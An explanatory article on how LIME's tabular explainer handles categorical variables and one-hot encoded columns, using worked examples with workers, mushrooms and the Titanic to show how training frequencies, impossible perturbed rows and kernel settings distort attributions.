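# How one-hot encoding of categorical features distorts LIME explanations

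## How does LIME explain a prediction from a table, and where do yes/no indicators come in?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It treats the model as a black box that takes in data and returns a number, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, collects the black box's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model serve as the explanation. The reasoning is that even a very complicated model may behave roughly linearly near a particular input.

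Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tried it on text and images. One of their black-box models sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject, a problem the accuracy figure didn't reveal.

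LIME has used yes/no indicators from the start. For text, it gives each word an indicator that is 1 if the word is still in the altered copy and 0 if LIME has removed it. For images, it gives each patch of similar pixels an indicator that is 0 if LIME has grayed out the patch. The black box may work on different inputs, such as numerical word embeddings or three colour values per pixel, but LIME uses indicators in its explanation so that a person can read the result.

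For text and images, a 0 means that the word or patch has been removed. In a table, most black boxes require a value in every cell, so LIME cannot delete a person's occupation. It has to substitute another occupation, and a 0 means that the original has been replaced. Much of the trouble with categorical variables (those whose values are names rather than quantities, such as occupation) starts with this substitution.

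### From a table to a list of attributions

LIME's public Python library includes a version for tables. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed its default settings mathematically for numerical columns; LIME treats categorical columns in nearly the same way. Suppose a table of workers has three columns (age, weekly hours and occupation) and a black box estimates the probability that a worker earns more than $50,000 a year. The explained instance, the row whose prediction LIME is to explain, is a 42-year-old who works 44 hours a week in Sales.

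LIME begins by collecting statistics from the training table. For occupation, it counts how often each value occurs, for example 45 percent Sales, 35 percent Clerical and 20 percent Farming. It cuts each numerical column at the quartiles into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the rows, and then treats each bin much like a category. One age bin might cover 37 to 48, and one hours bin might cover 40 to 45.

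Next, LIME generates perturbed rows, the altered copies that it will send to the black box. By default there are 5,000, the first of which is the unaltered instance being explained. LIME fills each row column by column, drawing each value independently of the others. It picks an occupation at random according to the training frequencies, so roughly 45 percent of the perturbed rows have Sales. For age, it picks a bin and then draws an age within that bin from a truncated bell curve. Two columns may be highly correlated in the training data, but as Garreau and von Luxburg put it, "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling". A perturbed row can therefore combine values that rarely or never occur together in reality.

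LIME keeps two versions of each perturbed row. The first holds actual values, and the black box receives only this version. The second holds an indicator for each column, which is 1 if the row's value matches the explained instance's value (or falls into the same bin) and 0 otherwise. The linear model uses only these indicators. The table below shows the explained instance and three possible perturbed rows.

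| Row | Age | Hours | Occupation | Indicators | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained instance | 42 | 44 | Sales | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Perturbed row A | 39 | 43 | Clerical | 1, 1, 0 | 0.74 |
| Perturbed row B | 25 | 42 | Farming | 0, 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| Perturbed row C | 61 | 20 | Clerical | 0, 0, 0 | 0.41 |

The weights in the last column make the explanation "local": rows that resemble the explained instance count for more. The library computes them as

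weight = exp(−d² / (2w²)), with w = 0.75 × √(number of columns).

Here d is the Euclidean distance between a row's indicators and those of the explained instance. The explained instance's indicators are all 1, so d² is the number of columns where the row doesn't match it. With three columns, the width w is about 1.30, which gives the weights shown.

These defaults are less local than LIME's name suggests. With the default width, the number of columns cancels out of the formula, and the weight is about exp(−0.89 × share of mismatched columns). A perturbed row that doesn't match the explained instance in any column still gets a weight of 0.41, so rows that have little in common with the instance still have a real influence on the result.

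(Readers who compare sources will find other versions of the formula. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the weighting without the factor 2, and Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as the square root of 0.75 times the number of columns, which is somewhat wider than the one in the library's code. The version above is the code's.)

Users can set the width, though there is no obviously right choice. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the two extremes. With a very large width, every row counts, and a simple linear model has to summarise the whole black box. With a very small width, only rows that match in every column count. Their indicators are all 1, so there is nothing to compare and the linear model misses the relevant information. The paper also proves that some settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

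LIME then fits the surrogate model, the simple weighted linear model that stands in for the black box near the explained instance. In the example it has the form

g = β₀ + β₁ × (same age bin) + β₂ × (same hours bin) + β₃ × (same occupation),

where each term in brackets is one of the 0/1 indicators. LIME chooses the coefficients so that g comes as close as possible to the black box's outputs. More exactly, it minimises the sum, over all perturbed rows, of weight × (black-box output − g)², plus a penalty of λ × (β₁² + β₂² + β₃²). A linear fit with such a penalty is a ridge regression. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, but at the default of λ = 1 it hardly matters: with 5,000 perturbed rows, Garreau and von Luxburg found the result indistinguishable from ordinary least squares, and the pull became visible only when they raised λ to the order of the number of rows. The 2016 paper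 took a slightly different route. It selected a fixed number of features with the Lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted plain least squares to the features that remained.

LIME reports an indicator's coefficient as that feature's contribution, called its attribution. If the attribution for occupation is 0.12, the surrogate's estimate is 12 percentage points higher for rows with Sales than for rows with another occupation, provided the other two indicators stay the same. A negative attribution means the estimate is lower.

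By default, the explanation lists at most ten features. According to LIME's documentation, the library picks them one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer; otherwise it fits all the features together and keeps those with the largest coefficients. It then fits the surrogate again on the selected features alone. A copy of the fitting function in TensorWatch, a toolkit for monitoring machine-learning experiments, shows that LIME finally sorts the features by the absolute size of their attributions, so a strongly negative attribution appears above a weakly positive one. A feature missing from the list does not necessarily have an attribution of zero, since other features may have been selected ahead of it. The attributions also vary a little from run to run because the perturbed rows are random, so Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran LIME 100 times on the same instance in their experiments.

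### Why models need one-hot encoding

Many black boxes accept only numbers, so occupations such as Clerical, Farming and Sales have to be converted before training. The simplest way is to assign integer codes, such as 0, 1 and 2, but this works badly in many models because the codes introduce a meaningless order and meaningless distances. A linear model has one coefficient for the column, which forces the effect of Farming to lie exactly halfway between those of Clerical and Sales. A decision tree that splits on thresholds needs two splits to separate Farming from the other two occupations.

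One-hot encoding avoids this. It replaces a categorical variable that has n values with n columns, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. The example has three values and so needs three columns:

| Occupation | occupation_Clerical | occupation_Farming | occupation_Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Farming | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sales | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of these one-hot columns records the answer to a yes/no question, such as "is the occupation Sales?", so a linear model can learn a separate coefficient for each occupation. Analysts often drop one column because it can be worked out from the others. The value whose column they drop becomes the reference category, represented by 0s in all the remaining columns.

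### One same-value indicator or n one-hot columns

LIME and one-hot encoding are easy to confuse because both turn a categorical variable into zeros and ones. LIME creates a single same-value indicator for the variable, which records whether a perturbed row has the same occupation as the explained instance. One-hot encoding creates a column for each occupation (or one fewer, if the analyst drops a reference category), and each column records whether a row has that particular occupation. The form of the table the user gives LIME determines which kind of indicator the surrogate uses.

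If occupation is a single column of integer codes, the user can declare it categorical by listing its position in the `categorical_features` parameter. LIME then builds one same-value indicator, as in the worked example, and prints one attribution under the label "occupation=Sales". That attribution compares Sales with a mixture of all the other occupations.

Often, however, the user has already split occupation into one-hot columns to train the black box, and passes the same table to LIME. The table does not indicate that the three columns belong together. According to LIME's documentation, any column the user does not list as categorical "will be considered continuous." LIME therefore computes quartiles for a column of zeros and ones, just as it would for age. In a column that is mostly 0, this leaves one bin for the zeros and one for the ones, and the explanation contains labels such as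 "occupation_Farming <= 0.00", which means that the person does not work in Farming. Each column gets its own indicator and its own attribution. LIME also draws each column independently, so a perturbed row can have two occupations or none.

For the 42-year-old in Sales, the two forms compare as follows.

| | Declared categorical | One-hot columns |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation as LIME receives it | 2 (the code for Sales) | 0, 0, 1 |
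| Indicators for occupation in the surrogate | 1 | 3 |
| Labels in the explanation | occupation=Sales | occupation_Clerical <= 0.00 |
| | | occupation_Farming <= 0.00 |
| | | 0.00 < occupation_Sales <= 1.00 |

Listing the three one-hot columns as categorical would change their labels (to "occupation_Farming=0", for instance), but LIME would still count three separate features, so the two forms would remain different.

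A model trained on one-hot columns needs them as input, but LIME does not. The user can give LIME the original occupation column and write a short function that one-hot encodes the column in each perturbed row before the row reaches the model. The explanation depends on which form of the table LIME perturbs.

In *Materials towards Homework 3*, a teaching notebook from the University of Warsaw, pbiecek and hbaniecki (2022) explained a model's prediction of whether one passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. Their class variable has seven values because it also covers four groups of crew. They one-hot encoded it and dropped the column for first class, which left six columns. The explanation had ten lines, six of them about class: one for third class, in which the passenger travelled, and five for groups to which the passenger did not belong. When they declared class categorical instead,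 the same passenger's explanation had a single line for it, "class=3rd". They trained a second model for that version, so some of the difference in the numbers may come from the model, but the change from six lines to one comes from the form of the table.

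## What does LIME measure when a variable is declared categorical, and what does it hide?

When a user declares a variable categorical, LIME gives it a single attribution, like the "class=3rd" line in the Titanic example. That attribution is the black box's average output over perturbed rows that share the explained instance's value, minus its average output over perturbed rows with any other value. Because the second average mixes all the other values, the attribution can be zero for a variable that strongly affects the black box. It can also change sign when the training frequencies change, even if the black box stays the same.

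### Why the attribution is a difference between two averages

Suppose first that occupation is the only column. The surrogate is then g = β₀ + β₁ × (same occupation), which gives β₀ for rows with another occupation and β₀ + β₁ for rows with Sales. Least squares makes each estimate equal to the average output in its group, so the attribution β₁ is the average output for Sales minus the average for all other occupations.

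With more columns, the attributions could in principle interfere with each other. In a survey of real workers, people in Sales might also work longer hours, and a regression would have to divide the credit between occupation and hours. LIME avoids this because it draws the columns independently and because the weight of a row splits into one factor per column:

weight = a^(number of mismatched columns), with a = exp(−1 / (2w²)).

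In the three-column example a is 0.74, and each further mismatch multiplies the weight by 0.74 again. Neither the sampling nor the weighting ties one column to another, so the indicators remain uncorrelated in the weighted sample. When indicators are uncorrelated, each has the same coefficient as it would have on its own. The result for one column carries over to any number of columns:

attribution = weighted average output when the value matches − weighted average output when it differs.

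This holds for any black box, as long as there are many perturbed rows and the ridge penalty is negligible. It also means that the features LIME selects for its final list get nearly the same attributions whichever others it selects. Garreau and von Luxburg proved a formula for numerical columns that rearranges into the same difference, assuming that all bins of a column are equally likely. The argument above does not need that assumption, which quartiles guarantee but occupations rarely satisfy.

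The second average deserves a closer look. A row with Clerical and a row with Farming both mismatch Sales, so both get the same factor a for that column. The weighting therefore leaves the mix of other occupations as it was, and the mix follows the training frequencies. Write m(v) for the weighted average output of perturbed rows with value v, and p(v) for the training frequency of v. Then

attribution = m(own value) − [sum of p(v) × m(v) over all other values] / [1 − p(own value)].

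In the worker example, the frequencies were 45 percent Sales, 35 percent Clerical and 20 percent Farming. Suppose the average outputs are 0.34 for Sales, 0.26 for Clerical and 0.15 for Farming. The average over the other occupations is (0.35 × 0.26 + 0.20 × 0.15) / 0.55 = 0.22, and the attribution is 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12. On average, a move from Sales to Clerical lowers the output by 0.08 and a move from Sales to Farming lowers it by 0.19, so the attribution matches neither change.

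The same number comes out if one starts from the average over all three occupations, Sales included, which is 0.274:

attribution = [m(own value) − average over all values] / [1 − p(own value)] = 0.066 / 0.55 = 0.12.

This version shows that an attribution is positive when the value's average output is above the average for the whole variable, and that the division enlarges the attributions of common values. If 90 percent of the training rows had Sales, LIME would report ten times the difference between the average output for Sales and the overall average.

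### When the other columns drop out

The formula becomes simpler if the black box is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each column. Age and hours then add the same amount, on average, to rows with Sales and to rows with other occupations, so they cancel in the subtraction. If g(v) is the contribution of occupation v, what remains is

attribution = g(own value) − average of g over the other values, weighted by their training frequencies.

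The formula no longer contains the kernel width or anything about age and hours. Garreau and von Luxburg obtained the matching result for numerical columns: in an additive model, a column's attribution depends only on that column's part of the model.

Some predictions are close to additive. In a tutorial that comes with the LIME library, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) identifies iris species from petal and sepal measurements. For one flower, the forest's probability of the species setosa is 1.0. Increasing petal width lowers it to 0.48, increasing petal length lowers it to 0.55, and increasing both lowers it to 0.03. The separate drops of 0.52 and 0.45 add up to 0.97, which equals the joint drop.

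But LIME explains a classifier's probabilities, and many classifiers are not additive in probability. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, adds up contributions on the log-odds scale and then converts the total to a probability. A contribution of 1 on the log-odds scale raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. The attribution for occupation therefore depends partly on the ages and hours in the perturbed rows.

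### How many rows are enough

The formula's two conditions, many rows and a negligible penalty, are usually met. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients settle near their theoretical values once there are enough perturbed rows. Their theorem requires more than 10¹⁶ rows for ten columns with four bins each, but that is a worst-case guarantee. In their experiments with 5,000 rows on linear models with 10 and 20 columns, the average coefficients matched the theory.

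LIME's attributions are less reliable for rare values. For a worker in Sales, the ridge penalty shrinks the attribution by only about 0.1 percent. But if the explained instance has an occupation that occurs in one in 300 training rows, only about 17 of the 5,000 perturbed rows will share it. The penalty then shrinks the attribution by roughly 8 percent, and chance affects the average much more.

The problem is worse for an occupation that never occurs in the training table. LIME cannot draw it, so the only row with a matching indicator is the explained instance itself. The attribution depends on that single row, and the penalty roughly halves the attribution. Garreau and von Luxburg's theory does not cover the corresponding numerical case, in which the explained instance lies outside the range of the training data.

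### A poisonous mushroom

The library's tutorial also tests the interpretation on a categorical variable. Its data describe mushrooms by 22 properties, such as cap shape, odor and habitat, and the model predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous. A random forest of 500 trees, trained on one-hot columns, classified every mushroom in the test set correctly. LIME received the original 22 columns, so every perturbed mushroom had exactly one odor.

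The mushroom being explained has a foul odor, and the forest's probability that it is poisonous is 1.0. According to the tutorial, the attribution for "odor=foul" means the probability would be 0.24 lower, on average, if the odor were not foul. To check this, the tutorial replaces the odor with each of the eight alternatives in turn and leaves the other 21 properties unchanged.

| Odor | Share of training rows | Share of non-foul rows | P(poisonous) | Drop from 1.0 |
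|---|---|---|---|---|
| foul (actual) | 26.3% | | 1.00 | |
| none | 43.5% | 59.1% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| spicy | 7.2% | 9.8% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| fishy | 7.1% | 9.6% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| almond | 5.1% | 6.9% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| anise | 4.9% | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| pungent | 3.2% | 4.3% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| creosote | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| musty | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The average probability for the other odors, weighted by the shares in the third column, is 0.77, so the true gap for this mushroom is 0.23. The tutorial gives the surrogate's weight as 0.24 in one sentence and 0.26 in another, perhaps because its text mixes results from two runs. Both figures are close to the true gap.

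The two figures could have differed, because the substitution test keeps the mushroom's other 21 properties fixed, while the surrogate averages over rows in which all 22 vary. With the tutorial's kernel width of 3, slightly narrower than the default of about 3.5, even a perturbed mushroom that matches the original in none of the 22 properties has a weight of 0.29. The agreement suggests that odor has about the same effect for this mushroom as it has on average across the perturbed ones. If odor interacted strongly with other properties in the model, the two figures could differ widely.

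The average of 0.23 hides the difference between removing the smell, which lowers the probability by 0.30, and swapping it for another smell, which lowers it by only 0.11 to 0.14. None of the eight substitutions in the table comes close to the average. Odorless mushrooms make up 59 percent of the comparison group and account for about 78 percent of the gap. If the eight alternatives were equally common, the gap would be 0.14 for the same forest and mushroom.

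Rare values hardly affect the average. Suppose the forest gave a musty version of this mushroom a probability of 0 instead of 0.88, reversing its prediction. The average for the other odors would fall by only 0.004, because musty mushrooms are rare in the training data.

The forest's predicted probability that this mushroom is poisonous would still be at least 0.70 with any other odor, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the forest classifies it as poisonous because of its foul odor.

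### How opposite effects cancel

In the mushroom example, all the substitutions move the probability in the same direction. When they move it in opposite directions, the attribution can fall to zero. Suppose a variable has three values, and the black box returns 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C, whatever the other columns contain. The instance being explained has A.

| B's share of the other values | C's share | Average output of the others | Attribution for A |
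|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.3 | +0.2 |

In the first row, the attribution is zero even though changing the value to B would raise the output by 0.4 and changing it to C would lower it by 0.4. LIME would put this variable at the bottom of its list or leave it out. For an instance with B, the same variable could easily top the list, because its attribution is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if all three values are equally common.

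A variable that the black box ignores also gets an attribution of zero, apart from sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg proved this for numerical columns and confirmed it on a wine-quality model that ignored six of its columns. For categorical variables it follows from the formula, since all values of an ignored variable have the same average output. But a variable with an attribution of zero may still affect the output, because its effects in different directions can cancel out.

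The other two rows of the table show the effect of the training frequencies. The black box and the explained instance are the same, but the attribution moves from −0.2 to +0.2. Only the relative frequencies of B and C matter here; making A rarer or more common would change nothing. In general, the attribution lies between the smallest and the largest gap to another value, and the training frequencies determine where.

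These frequencies come from the table that the user gives LIME, which, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, need not be the table on which the black box was trained. According to LIME's documentation, the user can also supply the frequencies directly through the `training_data_stats` parameter. If two analysts explained the same loan decision by the same model, one might use customer records from a region where B is common and the other from a region where C is common. They could then report opposite signs for the same variable without either making a mistake.

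LIME counts every other value of a categorical variable as equally far from the explained instance. It can't treat Clerical as closer to Sales than Farming is, so a narrower kernel doesn't solve the problem.

The problem does not arise for variables with only two values. If the values are "employed" and "unemployed", the comparison group contains only the other value, and in an additive model the attribution is exactly the difference between the two values' effects on the model's output.

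### What the indicator leaves out

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, analyse the same problem as a loss of information. Binning a numerical column loses some information, and merging all the bins except the one containing the explained instance loses more. A categorical column needs no binning, but LIME still merges all its categories except the explained instance's.

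They use a row of four bins to illustrate what merging loses. The first bin belongs to one class, the third and fourth belong to another, and the explained instance lies in the second. The bins separate the two classes well, but LIME gives the first, third and fourth the same indicator, 0, which erases the boundary between the classes. More detailed categories would not help, for the same reason. If an analyst split Clerical into ten job titles, the black box might treat each one differently, but a Sales worker's explanation would still compare Sales with one overall average.

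Because a 0 for occupation can stand for any of the other occupations, two perturbed rows can have identical indicators and very different outputs, and the surrogate treats the difference as noise. This lowers the R², a score LIME returns with each explanation to measure how much of the variation in the black box's outputs the surrogate reproduces. If the variable with values A, B and C were the only column, and B and C were equally common, the surrogate would estimate 0.5 for every row and the R² would be zero. A low R² can have other causes, so it suggests this problem but doesn't prove it.

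In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, the later journal version of this work, Sokol and Flach (2024) propose at most three bins per numerical column, with boundaries that follow the black box's predictions. They also recommend decision trees as surrogates. A tree can split a variable more than once, so it could keep B and C apart where a single yes/no indicator cannot. They also warn that how an analyst groups the values of a categorical variable might bias the explanation.

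### How the number of rows in each group affects the result

Sokol and Flach also worked out the least-squares solution for a surrogate with two indicators. Each perturbed row matches the explained instance in both columns, only the first, only the second, or neither. The coefficients depend on the black box's average output in each of these four groups and on the number of rows in each.

To see why the numbers of rows matter, suppose the two columns are occupation and hours, and the black box's average outputs are as follows.

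| | Hours match | Hours differ |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation matches | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Occupation differs | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A matching occupation raises the output by 0.6 among rows with matching hours and makes no difference among the other rows. The surrogate has only one coefficient for occupation, so that coefficient blends the two effects.

Sokol and Flach use a grid with three bins per column and one sampled point in each of the nine cells. One point matches in both columns, two match only in the first, two only in the second, and four in neither. A third of the points have matching hours, so the coefficient for occupation is 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0 = 0.2. If two thirds of the points had matching hours, the coefficient would be 0.4. (This calculation leaves out the kernel weights, which would shift the blend slightly towards matching rows.)

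These numbers follow from the training frequencies, and LIME's users do not choose them directly. When occupation and hours interact, the attribution for occupation depends on how common the other occupations and the explained instance's hours are. The paper's troubling conclusion is that someone who controls the sample can manipulate the explanation without changing the black-box model.

They also conclude, incorrectly, that rows matching the explained instance in neither column can only shift the intercept β₀ and cannot affect the two attributions. These rows would have no effect on the attributions if the surrogate had no intercept, but LIME's surrogate has one. In the example, if the average output of these rows falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a matching occupation then raises the output by 0.3 when hours differ, and the coefficient for occupation in the nine-cell grid doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

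### What the theory implies for linear models and trees

Garreau and von Luxburg's theory covers numerical columns with equally likely bins, a surrogate without a ridge penalty and an explanation that includes every column. We can still learn a good deal about categorical columns from their results, because the merging step is the same for both types of column.

For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the attribution of a numerical column is the model's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average value in the explained instance's bin and the average over the other bins. This difference can be zero if the instance's bin is in the middle. They demonstrated this with data spread evenly between −10 and 10. With five bins, the middle one is centred on 0 and the other four balance around it, so the attribution for an instance in the middle bin is zero however large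 the coefficient is. With four bins, no bin is in the middle. An instance just above 0 falls into the bin centred on 2.5, and its attribution is 3.3 times the coefficient. An instance just below 0 gets −3.3 times the coefficient, although the model treats the two almost identically.

The A, B and C example is the categorical counterpart. A linear model trained on one-hot columns has a coefficient for each occupation, which plays the role of g in the additive formula. The attribution is the coefficient of the explained instance's occupation minus the weighted average of the others. The user can avoid the cancellation for a numerical column by changing the number of bins, but the values of a categorical variable are fixed. Any value whose coefficient is near the average of the others will seem unimportant.

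Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, describes a different way for a feature to disappear. They used LIME to explain the linear model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally. With a kernel width of 1, the attributions were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second feature vanished. But they weighted rows by their distance in the original numbers, whereas the library counts mismatched indicators. Their later paper uses the library's weights, and there the kernel width has no effect on the attributions of a linear model. The width still matters for other models. In a test on a model trained on wine data, one attribution changed sign as they varied it.

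LIME can also mislead when it explains a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into regions and returns one value for each. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME can give a feature a positive attribution even where the tree's output is constant, if the tree returns a high value in another region that includes the explained instance's value for that feature.

The same thing can happen with occupations. Suppose a tree returns 0.8 for Sales workers with more than 45 hours a week and 0.2 for everyone else. The explained instance is a Sales worker with 44 hours, so the output is 0.2. It would be 0.2 in any other occupation too, so occupation makes no difference for this person. But some of the perturbed Sales rows have more than 45 hours. If those hours form one of the four bins, these rows carry about 23 percent of the Sales rows' total weight. The average output is then 0.2 + 0.23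 × 0.6 = 0.34 for Sales and 0.2 for the other occupations. LIME therefore gives Sales an attribution of about +0.14, although occupation affects the output only for people who work more than 45 hours.

Garreau and von Luxburg note that such alignments are less common in tables with many columns, so the effect is less visible there. The effect also carries over to random forests, because LIME's attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions, so a forest's attribution is the average of its trees' attributions.

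A narrower kernel helps up to a point. It gives more weight to rows that match the explained instance in the other columns, which moves the attribution towards the result of the substitution test. In the tree example, reducing the width from 1.30 to 0.5 lowers the false attribution from 0.14 to about 0.06. At much smaller widths, the mismatched rows have so little weight that the ridge penalty shrinks even genuine attributions towards zero. At a width of 0.25, it would reduce a genuine attribution of 0.12 to less than 0.01. Garreau and von Luxburg also saw attributions fall to zero at very small widths in their experiments on the wine data.

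## What goes wrong when LIME is given the one-hot columns themselves?

In the worker and mushroom examples, LIME received each categorical variable as a single column. If the user passes one-hot columns instead, more than half of the perturbed rows can have two occupations or none. The attributions then depend on the black box's predictions for these impossible rows. The extra columns also make the explanation less local. With the default settings, a column that is 1 in more than three quarters of the rows drops out of the explanation.

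LIME's developers did not intend it to be given one-hot columns. Lightrun's *Lime with pipeline* reproduces a GitHub discussion in which a user tried to explain a model that included such columns. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, the library's maintainer, replied in February 2018 that LIME's explainer for tables assumes "each column represents a feature (i.e. it's not one-hot encoded)". He advised the user to split the pipeline in two so that LIME receives the data before it is encoded. The mushroom tutorial on nbviewer explains that one-hot columns are kept away from LIME because "the explainer must make sure that a categorical feature only has one value".

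But LIME does not check for one-hot columns. It accepts them without a warning and returns an explanation that looks normal.

### How many perturbed rows are impossible

In the example of the 42-year-old in Sales, the table now has five columns: age, hours and three one-hot columns. LIME sets each one-hot column separately, following its frequency in the training data, so occupation_Clerical is 1 in 35 percent of the perturbed rows, occupation_Farming in 20 percent and occupation_Sales in 45 percent. Because the columns are set separately, their 0s and 1s can occur in eight combinations.

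| Clerical | Farming | Sales | Meaning | Share of rows | Mismatched columns | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Sales | 23.4% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Clerical | 15.4% | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Farming | 7.2% | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no occupation | 28.6% | 1 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Clerical and Sales | 12.6% | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Farming and Sales | 5.9% | 1 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Clerical and Farming | 3.9% | 3 | 0.59 |
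| 1 | 1 | 1 | all three | 3.2% | 2 | 0.70 |

The weights are calculated on the assumption that age and hours match. Only the first three combinations can occur in reality, and they make up 46 percent of the rows. The most common combination is a worker with no occupation.

If a variable has n equally common values, each column is 1 with probability 1/n, and

- exactly one column is on with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1),
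- no column is on with probability (1 − 1/n)^n.

With seven equally common values, 40 percent of the perturbed rows are valid, meaning exactly one column is on, while 34 percent have none on and 26 percent have several. Adding more values lowers the valid share only slightly, because it never falls below 1/e, or about 37 percent. The share is higher when some values are more common than others. If one of three values has 90 percent of the training rows and the others have 5 percent each, 82 percent of the perturbed rows are valid.

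The share of valid rows falls quickly as variables are added, because a row is valid only if every variable in it is valid. With two variables of seven equally common values each, 16 percent of the rows are valid. With eight such variables, only about 3 of LIME's 5,000 rows would describe a possible person. Real variables usually have uneven frequencies, so the share of valid rows would be higher in practice.

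Dropping one column for a reference category removes much of the problem, because a row of zeros is then valid and stands for that category. With seven equally common values and six columns, 79 percent of the rows are valid. But LIME produces the reference category whenever all six columns happen to be 0, so that category appears in 40 percent of the rows, although it makes up only 14 percent of the training data.

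LIME could avoid impossible rows if it sampled related columns jointly. The project's list of planned features, found in a copy of the code on uithub, includes better sampling for tables, possibly through "some form of conditional sampling", in which the value of one column would influence the next.

### Why it matters what the black box returns for impossible rows

When LIME is given the one-hot columns themselves, it can create rows with two occupations. No training row has two occupations, so the training data doesn't determine what the black box should return for such a row. LIME also creates unlikely rows when it handles categorical variables properly, such as a 19-year-old retiree. Those rows are still valid inputs, though the black box may have seen few people like that in training.

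A small example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose two models ignore age and hours and calculate a worker's probability of a high income as follows:

- Model A: 0.26 + 0.08 × Sales − 0.11 × Farming
- Model B: 0.26 × Clerical + 0.15 × Farming + 0.34 × Sales

The two models give the same output for every real worker: 0.34 for Sales, 0.26 for Clerical and 0.15 for Farming. They differ only on impossible rows, but LIME's explanations of the same Sales worker are very different for the two models.

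| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for no occupation | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Output for Farming and Sales | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Attribution for occupation_Sales (1) | +0.08 | +0.34 |
| Attribution for occupation_Clerical (0) | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| Attribution for occupation_Farming (0) | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| Attribution for a single same-value indicator | +0.12 | +0.12 |

Not working in Farming raises the estimate according to the first explanation and lowers it according to the second. Each attribution correctly compares the model's average output with the Farming column off and with it on, but in most of the rows being averaged, the person doesn't have exactly one occupation. If LIME receives occupation as a single column, it sends only valid rows to the black box, so the two models get the same attribution.

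Model A treats Clerical as the reference category, so its attributions still make sense as comparisons with Clerical workers. In an additive model, each column has the same effect whatever the others contain, so the impossible rows don't distort the result. Model B uses all three columns and no intercept. When a linear model has an intercept as well as all the one-hot columns, infinitely many sets of coefficients give the same predictions for real workers. The training method determines which set the model uses, often through a penalty on large coefficients, and LIME's attributions depend on that set.

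Decision trees have a similar problem. Suppose a tree first tests whether the occupation is Sales and then, if it isn't, whether it is Farming. A row with both columns on counts as Sales. If the tree tested for Farming first, the same row would count as Farming. The order can change the attributions even though it makes no difference for real workers.

A dishonest developer could also easily exploit impossible rows by having a model add up the occupation columns and return a harmless-looking result whenever the total isn't 1. With the two seven-value variables above, the model could recognise 84 percent of LIME's rows in this way while treating real applicants as before. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that Slack and colleagues have shown that a developer can hide a biased model behind innocent-looking LIME explanations by exploiting the model's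 behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

### Three ways to pass one-hot columns

Users give LIME one-hot columns under three settings, and the output looks different in each. For the Farming column of the Sales worker, the code gives the following.

| Setting | Values in perturbed rows | Label | Value displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not declared categorical, binning on (default) | 0 or almost exactly 1 | occupation_Farming <= 0.00 | 0.00 |
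| Not declared categorical, binning off | any number, such as 0.37 or −0.12 | occupation_Farming | 0.00 |
| Each column declared categorical | 0 or 1 | occupation_Farming=0 | True |

When LIME bins a one-hot column, as it does by default, the black box receives zeros that are exactly 0 but ones that are just below 1. This happens because LIME draws each value from a bell curve within its bin, and the library adds 10⁻¹¹ to the curve's standard deviation so that it is never zero. The difference doesn't matter for most models. But if the user's prediction function converts the columns to integers by cutting off the decimals, every 1 in the perturbed rows becomes a 0. Every perturbed worker then has no occupation, and LIME finds that occupation has almost no effect.

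With binning turned off (`discretize_continuous=False`), LIME draws values for each column not declared categorical from a normal distribution with the column's mean and standard deviation. For a 0/1 column with a share p of ones, these are p and √(p(1 − p)). In the Farming column, p is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so about 31 percent of the drawn values are negative and 2 percent are above 1. Practically none are exactly 0 or 1, so every row except the unaltered first one is impossible.

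How much this matters depends on the black box. A linear model multiplies its coefficient by 0.37. A neural network receives inputs unlike any in its training data. A tree usually splits a 0/1 column at 0.5, so it treats 0.37 as 0. For common categories, this gives roughly the right frequency. For example, 23 percent of the perturbed Farming values are above 0.5, compared with a training frequency of 20 percent. For rare categories, the frequency is far too low. If an occupation has 2 percent of the training rows, only one or two of the 5,000 perturbed rows have a value above 0.5, compared with about 100 under default binning, so LIME has almost no evidence for that column's attribution.

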